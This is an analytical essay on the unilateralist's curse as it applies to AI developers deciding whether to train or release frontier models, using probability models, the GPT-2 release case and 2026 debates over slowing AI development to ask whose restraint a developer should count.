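# Which actors' restraint an AI developer should count when deciding whether to defer

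## The unilateralist's curse and the open question of who is in the group

The unilateralist's curse arises when many well-meaning actors can each take the same step alone. Someone then takes it too often, because the actor who most overestimates its value decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the standard model. In one example, about geoengineering, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs, and the temperature drops for all of them. A real case is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but the country had virtually none in the wild until 1859, when a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and rabbits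 became the country's most reviled pest.

AI developers are in a similar position. Any of several companies can train or release a more capable model, the effects reach far beyond that company, and nobody knows beforehand whether they will be good on balance. Here, "the initiative" means training or releasing such a model. An actor shows restraint when it does not take the initiative or when it states that nobody should. A developer defers when it expects the initiative to do more good than harm but holds back because of what others judge or do.

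The curse gives a developer a reason to defer at least some of the time, but it does not specify to whom. Rival companies are the obvious candidates. Researchers, safety organisations, the developer's own staff, governments and the public also have views, and they do not all agree. The actors whose restraint or judgement a developer counts are its reference class, and the choice of reference class can determine whether the developer goes ahead.

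### The model

Suppose N actors are each considering the same initiative. Its true value, V*, is its contribution to the common good, no matter who undertakes it. Nobody knows V*, so each actor forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, which is independent of the others' errors and as likely to be positive as negative. Each actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

If V* is negative, the right outcome is that nobody acts. Let p be the probability that a given actor's error is large enough to make a harmful initiative look beneficial. All N actors correctly refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead wrongly is

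P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Take V* = −1 and errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that the harm is as large as a typical error. An actor goes wrong when it overestimates by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The group does much worse:

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

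Mistakes in the other direction are too rare to make up for this. If the initiative is beneficial, with V* = +1, five actors miss it only when all five underestimate its value by more than 1, which has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Where any one actor can block an initiative, the most pessimistic actor decides instead, and good initiatives fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues point to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as a possible example.

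The actors in the model are not selfish, reckless or biased towards optimism. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), treats optimism bias as a separate danger that can lead even a lone actor to take a very harmful step. The result depends more on the actors' errors being independent. Five actors with identical errors would go wrong as often as one, 16% of the time. Real AI developers read the same papers and hire from one another, so the true figure for five of them presumably lies between 16% and 58%.

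### The stricter threshold

The same problem occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Bidders estimate an item's worth independently, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has paid too much. Unlike a bidder, who wants a good purchase for herself, an actor in the model wants what is good for everyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gives underbidding as the simplest cure in an auction. A rational bidder works out what the item is probably worth given that everyone else valued it less, and bids that amount.

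People do not reliably do this unprompted. In experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, buyers made bids that a seller could accept or refuse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares the results with several theories. When buyers faced a winner's curse, their mean bid was 3.78, where fully rational buyers would have bid about 3.00. In a version without the curse, the mean was 2.03, against a prediction of about 2.00, so the buyers could bid sensibly when winning was not bad news. A company with expert staff and weeks to think may do better, but only if it recognizes that a correction is needed.

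For the unilateralist's curse, the correction is to estimate V* on the assumption that one's own estimate is the highest of all. Only then does one's decision make a difference, since otherwise a more optimistic actor would have gone ahead anyway. Bostrom and colleagues write it as an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) × P(V*) / P(win)

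Here "win" means being the actor whose decision settles the matter. In practice, the correction means setting a higher threshold for acting. In the worked example, V* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. The errors are as before, and every actor uses the same threshold. A lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above 0. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

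With four actors and V* = −1, the stricter threshold cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. But if V* is +1, it also lowers that chance, from near certainty to about 94%.

Bostrom and colleagues remark that the calculation "typically requires knowing or estimating the number of other agents". That number can change the decision. A developer whose own estimate comes out at 0.8 should go ahead if it has one counterpart but hold back if it has three, even though its evidence about the initiative is the same in both cases.

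### Where the curse matters

Armstrong accepts the argument but doubts that it matters much in most of life. A chemist whose computer screening identifies a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch side effects. International negotiations can offer similar protection against pollution. He thinks the curse matters most where society lacks such protection: small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. In 2016, he wrote that future AI falls into all three categories.

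Bostrom and colleagues consider the broader objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored their peers. They reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that past societies may have punished dissent so heavily that the curse did some good by offsetting the pressure to conform. The second reply also implies that deferring more would make things worse in any field that is already too timid.

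Frontier AI does not look like such a field. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement on the need for tools to slow development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories accepted that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

Competitive pressure is a different problem from the unilateralist's curse. A company in a race may take a step it thinks is harmful because a rival will otherwise take it, whereas a company under the curse goes ahead because it mistakenly believes the step is good. Learning that others disagree can correct that mistake, but it does little for a company that already agrees with its critics and feels unable to stop. Developers probably face both problems at once, and the choice of whose restraint to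 count mainly helps with correcting mistaken beliefs.

### Every remedy needs a group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors should become less likely to act alone, by enough to lift the curse. They describe three ways to comply: actors can share information and reasoning with the others, adjust their own estimates, or keep their estimates but defer to the others in what they do.

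Each of these approaches requires some answer to who the other actors are, though not always a list of names. An actor needs to know whom to share information with, and the stricter threshold depends on how many actors there are. Deferring in action can mean holding a majority vote or imagining how one would go, and either way somebody has to decide who counts as a voter. Bostrom and colleagues even consider a rule under which the tallest actor able to take the initiative decides alone. This rule performs surprisingly well in their model, but each actor has to know whose height to compare with its own.

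Deferring to existing law settles who is in the group only within a jurisdiction, where a legislature or regulator has already decided whom the law covers. If every company defers to its own government, the government most optimistic about the initiative will permit it, so the unilateralist's curse then operates among nations.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a vote among the actors that could each take the initiative whatever the others do. They observe that this group is often fairly easy to identify. They also mention reasons to widen it, for instance to include competent judges or everyone affected, and reasons to narrow it, for instance to exclude an actor that would ignore the result. They leave these reasons as "topics for further discussion" without assessing them.

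### GPT-2, an early case

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and abuse. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Even capable actors were hard to list, since OpenAI noted that it was unclear whom to approach inside other organisations about unreleased work.

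Two attempts at replication ended in opposite decisions. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his copy and invited people to change his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online discussion of the case, quotes his account of what followed. He talked with three OpenAI researchers for an hour and remained unconvinced. He then spoke with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, and decided not to publish. He still stood by most of his argument, but he deferred because he wanted researchers to get into the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous. Leahy also reported that many of the people who responded to him, "maybe even a majority", fully supported release, so a head count of them might well have favoured publishing.

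Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University explained in *OpenGPT-2* why they published their replication of GPT-2. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling had replicated many of the results for about $50,000 in computing, so the group reasoned that a great many others could do the same. They saw this as a reason to publish, whereas Leahy had taken other actors' caution as a reason to wait. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

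The case does not show that the Brown group was wrong. OpenAI released the full model itself nine months after the first announcement, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse up to then. Leahy's copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published. By June 2024, anyone could train a model of that class for around $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

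### The candidates in 2026

Now take a developer in late 2026 with a finished model to release, or a training run ready to start. Its own estimate is favourable. It looks around and sees others holding back or objecting. Six groups might belong in its reference class:

- Rival developers. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave access to selected partners, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts.
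- Academic researchers. Five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time signed an open letter in 2025, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.
- Safety organisations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised that letter. Such groups study the risks and campaign on them, but most do not build frontier models.
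- Company staff. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some of these insiders think the problem fixable, and others want training to stop. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost to itself, and OpenAI that it has adopted new safety requirements.
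- Governments. The US government's export controls led to a suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
- The public. More than 50,000 people signed the 2025 letter, which also makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the ban. People who choose to sign a letter are not a sample of the population, so the number alone does not reveal what most people think.

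These groups push for different things, sometimes within days of each other. On a Sunday in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring (keeping a model's aims and conduct as intended, and checking that they are) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, three days before. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that on the Tuesday an Anthropic researcher announced he was leaving in protest at the race, and that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause". Bessent's reason, that China would not pause either, concerns the race and doesn't address whether the next model would do more good than harm.

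## Four ways in which an actor can count

Suppose a developer decides to count the academics who object to its next model. The developer could mean that more parties can launch such a model than it had thought, that the model is probably worth less than it had thought, that the academics are entitled to a vote, or that it will hold back if they do. If the academics can't build the model, they don't count in the first or last sense, because they can neither launch it nor withhold it. They may still know something the developer doesn't, and they may still deserve a vote.

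An actor can count in four roles: as a capable actor, a source of evidence, a party with a right to a say, or a partner. Some actors have several of these roles and some have none.

### The four roles

A capable actor could take the initiative itself, whatever the others do. Each one adds to N, the number of actors in the formula for the curse, and so raises the threshold that a developer's own estimate has to pass. An actor is incapable only if it has too little computing power, has no staff who know how, or faces a law that would stop it. Sometimes actors are capable only in combination. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, describes campaigners who cannot start a political movement alone, although any two of them can. None of them is a capable actor, but ten of them would make 45 possible pairs, and one over-optimistic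 pair is enough to start the movement.

An actor is a source of evidence if its judgement or conduct helps show whether the initiative is good. How much this evidence changes the developer's beliefs depends on the actor's abilities and incentives. A paid spokesman provides no evidence, because he would praise the model whatever its value. Someone who merely repeats a person the developer has already heard provides none either.

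A party with a right to a say has a claim on the decision whether or not it is correct. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this kind of deference is "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that the developer holds back even if it still thinks the objectors are wrong. People disagree about the basis of such a claim, and being affected by a decision is not always enough. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter on who should take part in democratic decisions, repeats the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a rejected suitor, who is deeply affected by someone's choice of spouse but has no vote on it.

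Someone can be right about the risks and still lack the authority to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a commercial race worsens the dangers of AI, but he wants people to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

A partner is an actor whose restraint makes the developer's own restraint worthwhile. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the leading American labs see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where no lab wants to slow down without some assurance that its rivals won't take advantage. Biologists once solved a similar problem. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium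 held until they met at Asilomar the following February and agreed on guidelines.

Partners need not have promised anything beforehand. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one lab stop its research on making models more capable and resume training if this does not lead others to pause. But an actor cannot be a partner if it has nothing to hold back, if it will go ahead regardless, or if nobody can tell what it is doing. In September 2026 the leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, pointed out that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" means or followed through.

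### Being able to act and being able to judge

Capable actors enter the formula for the curse through N. Sources of evidence enter it through p, each capable actor's chance of error.

With five capable labs and V* = −1, the chance of a wrongful launch was 58%. Adding a hundred academics who cannot build the model and whom the labs ignore does not change that chance, but adding five more capable labs raises it to 82%.

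Yet the academics may know more than all ten labs. Suppose each of the original five labs averages its own estimate with those of four academics, a different four for each lab, and everyone's errors are independent and equally large. Each lab then misjudges the initiative about 1% of the time instead of 16%, and the chance that any of them wrongly launches it falls from 58% to about 6%. The real gain would be smaller, because academics read the same papers as the labs and each other. Even so, adding a competent adviser makes a harmful launch less likely, whereas adding a capable lab makes it more likely.

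The essay on digital minds makes a similar calculation for ten campaigning organisations, each with a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful plan. All ten refrain only about 35% of the time. If criticism from inside and outside the organisations reduces each one's error rate to 3%, all ten refrain about 74% of the time.

Mixing up the two roles can lead labs to abandon good models. Under the worked example's assumptions, each of five labs should require an estimate of about 1.1 before it launches a model. If the labs added the hundred academics to N, even though the academics could never have launched a model, each lab would require about 2.5. A model with V* = +1 would then launch only about 30% of the time, compared with 95% under the correct threshold.

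The opposite mistake is to ignore people because they cannot build frontier models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does not build them. But while writing its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A rival lab with far more computing power would normally see neither, so METR was probably a better judge of the risks Anthropic posed.

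Being competent to judge does not give an actor a right to a say, either. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans separate the political legitimacy of technical decisions from the question of how far participation should extend beyond experts. Their approach sometimes favours more public involvement and sometimes less. Similarly, a developer might consult ten specialists about whether a safeguard works and a whole electorate about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

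### The six groups in the four roles

The table applies the scheme to a developer that is deciding whether to launch a frontier model.

| Actor | Capable actor? | Source of evidence? | Right to a say? | Partner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lab | Yes, if it has the computing power and staff | Yes, though commercial motives also shape what it does | No more than others who are affected | Yes, if it would hold back too and others can check |
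| Academic | Rarely | Yes, within the academic's field | As a member of the public | No, with no launch to forgo |
| Safety organisation | Usually not | Yes, especially with inside access | Not merely by being expert | No, but it can check on partners |
| Government | Seldom alone, though it could fund or take over a project | Yes, where it has tests or intelligence of its own | Yes, within its jurisdiction | Yes, with other governments |
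| Company staff | Not for training a model, but perhaps for leaking one | Yes, particularly those who work with unreleased models | Disputed, beyond their say as citizens | Not separately from their employer |
| The public | No | On effects that people know at first hand | Yes, on most accounts | No |

How an actor counts depends on the initiative. In 2019 academics were capable actors for GPT-2, as the replication at Brown University showed. A single employee cannot train a frontier model, but one who could copy its weights (its trained parameters) might be able to release it. For such a release, N would include every employee with access and could be far larger than the number of labs.

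One person can also appear in two rows. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement on tools for slowing AI development, include Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki. A rival that treated Anthropic's stated caution and Amodei's signature as separate opinions would count much the same view twice. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole field, but did not call on their employers to stop. The statement is mostly a request for partners, and it gives limited evidence about whether any particular model would do harm.

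### A lab that never considered the initiative

In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, all N actors are considering the initiative. In practice, a lab may be able to train a certain kind of model but never have thought of it. Its inaction is then no evidence against the idea, because it has formed no judgement. It adds to the risk of a wrongful launch only if it has the idea later, so a developer could weight it by the chance that it will. For example, if five labs are considering an initiative with V* = −1 and five more each have an even chance of coming to consider it, the chance of a wrongful launch is about 72%, compared with 58% for five labs and 82% for ten.

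Outsiders can't easily tell a lab that never had an idea from one that had it and kept quiet. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium releases more neutrons than it absorbs when it splits, and realised that a chain reaction could cause an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell nobody. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and Bostrom and colleagues find it plausible that some of them stayed silent for the same reason.

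The essay on digital minds suggests that an actor ask how confident it should be that nobody else has had the idea and, if others have, why nobody has visibly acted on it. Asking a rival directly is risky because the question may give the rival the idea, so a developer will often have to guess. The more obvious the next step is to people in the field, the less likely a capable lab is to have overlooked it.

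### A critic with no means to act

In November 2026, the day after Amodei published a second essay on slowing down, Lifland (2026) replied with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

Lifland was writing for the AI Futures Project, which is not a frontier developer. He therefore adds nothing to N, does not count as a partner, and would have no say in a vote among capable actors. But his lack of computing power does not weaken his argument or reduce his value as a source of evidence. If his argument persuades Anthropic, Anthropic will have changed its own estimate and has no need to defer to him. If it does not, an informed person's disagreement is still some evidence that Anthropic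 is too optimistic.

### A rival that will proceed regardless

In the model, the initiative has the same value whoever takes it, so if a rival is certain to launch, everyone else's choice makes no difference. Another developer would neither prevent harm by holding back nor add to it by going ahead.

In practice it does matter who acts. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when many actors can build powerful AI, "the 'how' matters enormously", because the risks depend on each developer's safeguards and training. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes one possible result, "benevolent preemption", in which a lab that believes its rivals are less safe feels morally bound to build powerful AI first. The paper calls this a unilateralist's curse. Unlike in the 2016 model, the labs disagree about whose version would be better as well as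 about the value of the technology. A lab that overrates its own safety will race when it should not, and several labs can make that mistake at once.

Such a rival is plainly not a partner, but it is less clear whether it should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each carry out a geoengineering project. Four will abide by a majority vote, and the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead with its project whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding the fifth, because it would influence the others without making the same sacrifice, and because exclusion might encourage nations to abide by votes. Neither reason concerns what the fifth nation knows. Its scientists may have excellent data on sulphate aerosols, and the other four would be foolish to ignore that data because of the government's conduct.

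A developer also has to establish that the rival will proceed regardless. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Lifland would test that assumption. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race "come what may", and then as slowly as possible without losing. Irving's proposal for a single lab would also test the assumption, because the pause gives rivals a chance to reveal whether they would follow. Pausing uses up some of the lead, so a developer that is barely ahead can't run the test for long.

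### Whether Armstrong's reply names the group

Armstrong's 2016 reply to the original paper gives no rule for which actors to count. He asks in which situations the curse matters, and discusses actors only in his examples.

Several of the examples fit one role or another. He observes that most cities could afford a geoengineering project, so there would be far more capable actors than the twenty nations in the original example. He criticises researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in the laboratory for relying on internal reviews and on reviewers "with closely aligned priorities", which is a worry about sources of evidence. He says international negotiations continue until all the powerful actors at least grudgingly accept the result and the weaker objectors are few and overruled. This describes how states settle such matters, and he offers no argument that the powerful ought to have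 the larger say.

He comes closest to naming particular actors when he writes about technology companies. A large company has more need to allow for the curse than a small one does, because it can bring a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to undo the harm. He therefore identifies who should make the correction, but not whose restraint they should count when they make it.

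### Different reference classes for one developer

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) assigns different tasks to different actors. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would verify companies' safety practices and report incidents. Frontier companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, and society "must have a say" in how people use the technology. Amodei does not include Chinese labs among the companies he wants to coordinate directly, but how far he thinks those companies can slow down depends on China's progress.

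*Who Should Decide?* supports this kind of division on more general grounds. It rejects the search for one principle that determines who takes part in every decision. A university might reasonably let a whole department, a committee, or a committee with outside experts choose a new lecturer, depending on its circumstances and the purpose of the appointment.

A developer with a finished model may need up to four reference classes. To set its threshold for launching, it should count every lab that could launch something comparable, including labs it distrusts. For evidence, it should look to whoever knows most about the model and its effects, whether or not they could build one. Its possible partners are the labs that would hold back if it did. The fourth class is the parties with a right to a say, whose decisions work differently from evidence. If a government with proper authority forbids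 the launch, another favourable safety test does not lift the ban. Official permission, however, gives a developer no reason to launch a model when it has good evidence that the model is harmful.

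## Counting only those able to build the system

The simplest reference class contains only the actors able to build the system. For a frontier model, these are the few competing labs with enough computing power and staff to train something comparable. A developer that uses this class for every purpose listens to its rivals and leaves out academics, safety organisations and the public, however much they know.

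Two of the rules that Bostrom and colleagues propose are based on a majority vote among everyone capable of taking the initiative. Under the first, actors promote such a vote, abide by the result and encourage others to do the same. Under the second, which is for actors that cannot communicate, each imagines how the vote would go and takes the initiative only if it expects a majority in favour.

### The case for capable actors

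Labs are easier to list than everyone competent to judge a model or everyone it will affect. Bostrom and colleagues consider this an advantage of counting only those able to build the system, though they say only that it holds in many cases. One of their historical examples is an exception. Until the late 1970s, people thought that only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Anyone who had listed the capable actors beforehand would have left out the magazine. A frontier training run takes far more equipment than a magazine article does, so a developer is less likely to overlook a rival lab, though it could still overlook a secret government project.

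The class also matches N in the model, which includes only capable actors because inaction is informative only from someone who could have acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* gives the example of several scientists who could each publish a dangerous paper. Publication is as likely to do good as harm, and each scientist has a private impression of which it would be. Suppose there are five of them and their impressions are right 75% of the time. As with the stricter threshold, a scientist with a favourable impression should consider only the case in which nobody else publishes. If the others simply follow their impressions, their silence means that all four think publication would be harmful. Given their impressions and her own, the chance that publication would do good is under 4%. She can infer this only because the others could have published, since someone with no paper to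 publish would have been silent whatever their impression.

This reasoning fails if everyone follows it. If all five scientists stay silent whatever their impressions, their silence carries no information, and each must again rely on her own judgement. The solution is for a scientist with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time, which with fifteen scientists means about 15% of the time. A harmful paper is then still published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acts on impressions alone. A majority vote among the fifteen would publish it less than 2% of the time.

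Voting works so well because the result depends on the median opinion rather than the most optimistic one. In the example with five labs and V* = −1, at least one lab wrongly favours going ahead 58% of the time, but a majority does so only 3% of the time. Labs can't match that by being cautious on their own, so a developer has a strong reason to get its rivals to vote if it can, or to predict their votes if it can do so accurately.

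Capable actors also face a real decision, because a lab that votes against a launch gives up something it could have done. This is one reason Bostrom and colleagues consider excluding a lab that would ignore the result. If every capable actor votes and abides by the result, nobody can launch in defiance of it. A unanimous vote by outsiders wouldn't prevent a launch, because any single lab could still go ahead.

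### Those who judged the project bad and never built the means

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main objection to this class in the 2016 paper itself. Some actors may be unable to take the initiative only because they judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means, so leaving them out might skew the vote towards those who favour it. A company that concluded ten years ago that ever more capable models would do harm, and spent its money on something else, would have no vote today if only frontier labs were counted.

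The skew can be large. Suppose again that V* = −1 and that errors have a standard deviation of 1. Many organisations consider entering the field, and each enters only if its estimate is above −0.5. (An organisation with a slightly negative estimate might enter to keep its options open.) About 31% of them enter. The average estimate is −1 among all the organisations that considered entering, but +0.14 among those that entered. Of the entrants, 51% favour going ahead, compared with 16% of the whole group.

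Each organisation in this example judged the initiative carefully, honestly and without self-interest, then acted on its judgement. Yet the average entrant thinks a harmful initiative is mildly good. Statisticians call this selection bias, which arises here because organisations entered the group based on their views of the initiative they are now judging.

A majority vote offers little protection against it. Five organisations drawn at random from everyone who considered the initiative would wrongly approve it 3% of the time, but five entrants would do so 53% of the time. At least one of the five entrants favours going ahead about 97% of the time, the rate the formula gives for twenty actors drawn at random. A developer that sets its threshold for five labs is therefore not cautious enough.

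The bias is weaker if deciding to enter a field and deciding to launch a particular model are partly separate questions. If an organisation's errors on the two questions have a correlation of 0.5, the average entrant overestimates the model's value by 0.57 instead of 1.14. Its average estimate is then −0.43, still well above the true value of −1.

Research on dangerous flu viruses probably has the same problem. Viruses have escaped even from high-security laboratories, and a virologist who thought such experiments too dangerous would most likely have chosen a different speciality. That person would not have been present for the internal reviews that Armstrong criticises.

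Capable actors can also be more cautious than everyone else. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most people cleared to read the papers thought leaking them would not serve the common good, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. But these people had agreed to keep secrets and were probably more reluctant to leak than the average citizen. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate might have voted for the leak.

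### The same bias among safety organisations

Safety organisations have the opposite selection bias to the labs, so a developer who consults them to correct for the labs' optimism may get estimates that are too pessimistic. Suppose the initiative is good, with V* = +1, and only people whose estimates are below −0.5 join a safety organisation. About 7% join, and all of them object. Their average estimate is −0.94, so they judge a beneficial initiative to be about as harmful as the labs' initiative actually was in the previous example.

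The table compares the two kinds of group when the initiative is harmful and when it is beneficial.

| | Harmful (V* = −1) | Beneficial (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| All who considered it: share in favour | 16% | 84% |
| Share that enter the field as labs | 31% | 93% |
| Labs: average estimate | +0.14 | +1.14 |
| Labs: share in favour | 51% | 90% |
| Share that join safety organisations | 69% | 7% |
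| Safety organisations: average estimate | −1.51 | −0.94 |
| Safety organisations: share in favour | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the safety organisations all object whether the initiative is good or bad, so their unanimity is no evidence either way. How strongly they object is a little more informative, and how many people have joined them is much more so. Real safety organisations are less uniform, because some people join them out of interest in the problems or to make a beneficial technology safer, and such members could well support a particular launch.

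People tend to overlook this sort of selection even when it costs them money. In Holt and Sherman's bidding experiments, buyers who faced a winner's curse bid too much. In another version, buyers who ignored a "loser's curse" bid too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* reports a mean bid of 0.74 in that version, where fully rational buyers would have bid about 1.00. A theory in which buyers completely ignore what a successful bid reveals predicted 0.81. The same oversight might make a developer too easily reassured by other labs and too easily alarmed by safety organisations.

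### Correcting for how a group formed

For both the labs and the safety organisations, it is better to ask how the group formed, and what one would expect to see from such a group if the initiative were harmful or beneficial. Averaging the two groups' opinions doesn't solve the problem, because their biases may differ in size.

Suppose five labs vote three to two in favour of a launch. If they were a random draw from everyone who had considered the initiative, this vote would be about five times as likely for a beneficial initiative as for a harmful one. But suppose they are entrants, as in the example above. If the initiative were beneficial, 90% of entrants would favour it, so two dissenters out of five would be surprising, whereas a roughly even split would be typical if it were harmful. The three-to-two vote is therefore about four and a half times as likely for a harmful initiative as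 for a beneficial one, so a developer should worry more about an even split among entrants than about an even split in a random sample.

The share of organisations that entered the field is also evidence of the initiative's value, and it can change what a developer should do. If 31% of those that considered the field entered, the true value is probably near −1. If 93% did, it is probably near +1. Suppose a developer has four rivals and an estimate of 1.3. The threshold for five labs in the worked example is about 1.1, so the developer would go ahead. It then learns that sixteen organisations considered the field and that eleven stayed out because their estimates were below −0.5. Assuming, as before, that its four rivals hold back, the expected value of the initiative drops to about −0.8. If only the five labs had considered the field and all had entered, the expected value would be about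 +0.4, because a rival's decision to enter is weak evidence of a higher value even if it later declines to launch.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. Eleven organisations that stayed out after reading the same pessimistic book would count for much less than eleven separate judgements. A developer can still count the labs able to build the system to work out who might launch it, but it should not assume their decisions reflect the judgement of everyone who has thought about the question.

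### Why most organisations stay out

Defenders of the capable-actor class can reply that few organisations stayed out of frontier AI on principle, and that most lack the money or can't hire the people. Suppose that nine in ten organisations could never have built a frontier model, and that the rest enter if their estimates are above −0.5. If a developer doesn't know why an organisation is absent from the field, the absence is weak evidence, since it is only 7% more likely if the initiative is harmful than if it is beneficial. If the developer knows that the organisation could have entered and chose not to, the absence is about ten times as likely if the initiative is harmful. About 35 absences of unknown cause provide as much evidence as one such refusal.

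Even an actor able to build the system may refuse for reasons other than thinking it harmful. According to Lawfare, Connor Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 to help establish norms for responsible release, so it would be a mistake to read his restraint as a judgement against the model itself.

Another reply is that those who stayed out are hard to identify. A company's decision not to start an AI programme seldom leaves a public record, and an organisation that weighed the risks and declined looks the same from outside as one that was never interested. The judgement may also be out of date, since an organisation that turned away from the field in 2016 was not assessing the model a developer has ready in 2026, or its safeguards.

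These two replies partly cancel each other out. A developer needs to find only the few organisations that had the money and talent to build a frontier model and still declined, which are much easier to identify. It can leave out the thousands that could never have afforded one, because their absence counts for so little. Large technology companies and governments with big research budgets are obvious candidates. Researchers who turned down or left jobs at frontier labs count too, since organisations need talent to build a frontier model. Surveys of researchers also reach some people who stayed out of the industry, though they rarely show why a particular person did.

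### How the class changes as costs fall

The set of capable actors is not fixed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes a large and growing number of independent actors in AI development, including AI labs, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities. Only a few of them could train the next frontier model. But *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that once some actors can build highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically, more and more others around the world will probably gain that ability unless somebody works to prevent it.

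Lower costs change which organisations are in the class, as well as how many. A very expensive project attracts only organisations that expect it to do a great deal of good, whereas a cheap one also attracts doubters. Suppose that 100 organisations consider a harmful initiative with V* = −1, and that as the price falls, organisations with lower estimates of its value also enter.

| Estimate needed to enter | Organisations that enter | Entrants in favour of going ahead |
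|---|---|---|
| Above +0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Above −0.5 | 31 | 16 |
| Above −1.5 | 69 | 16 |

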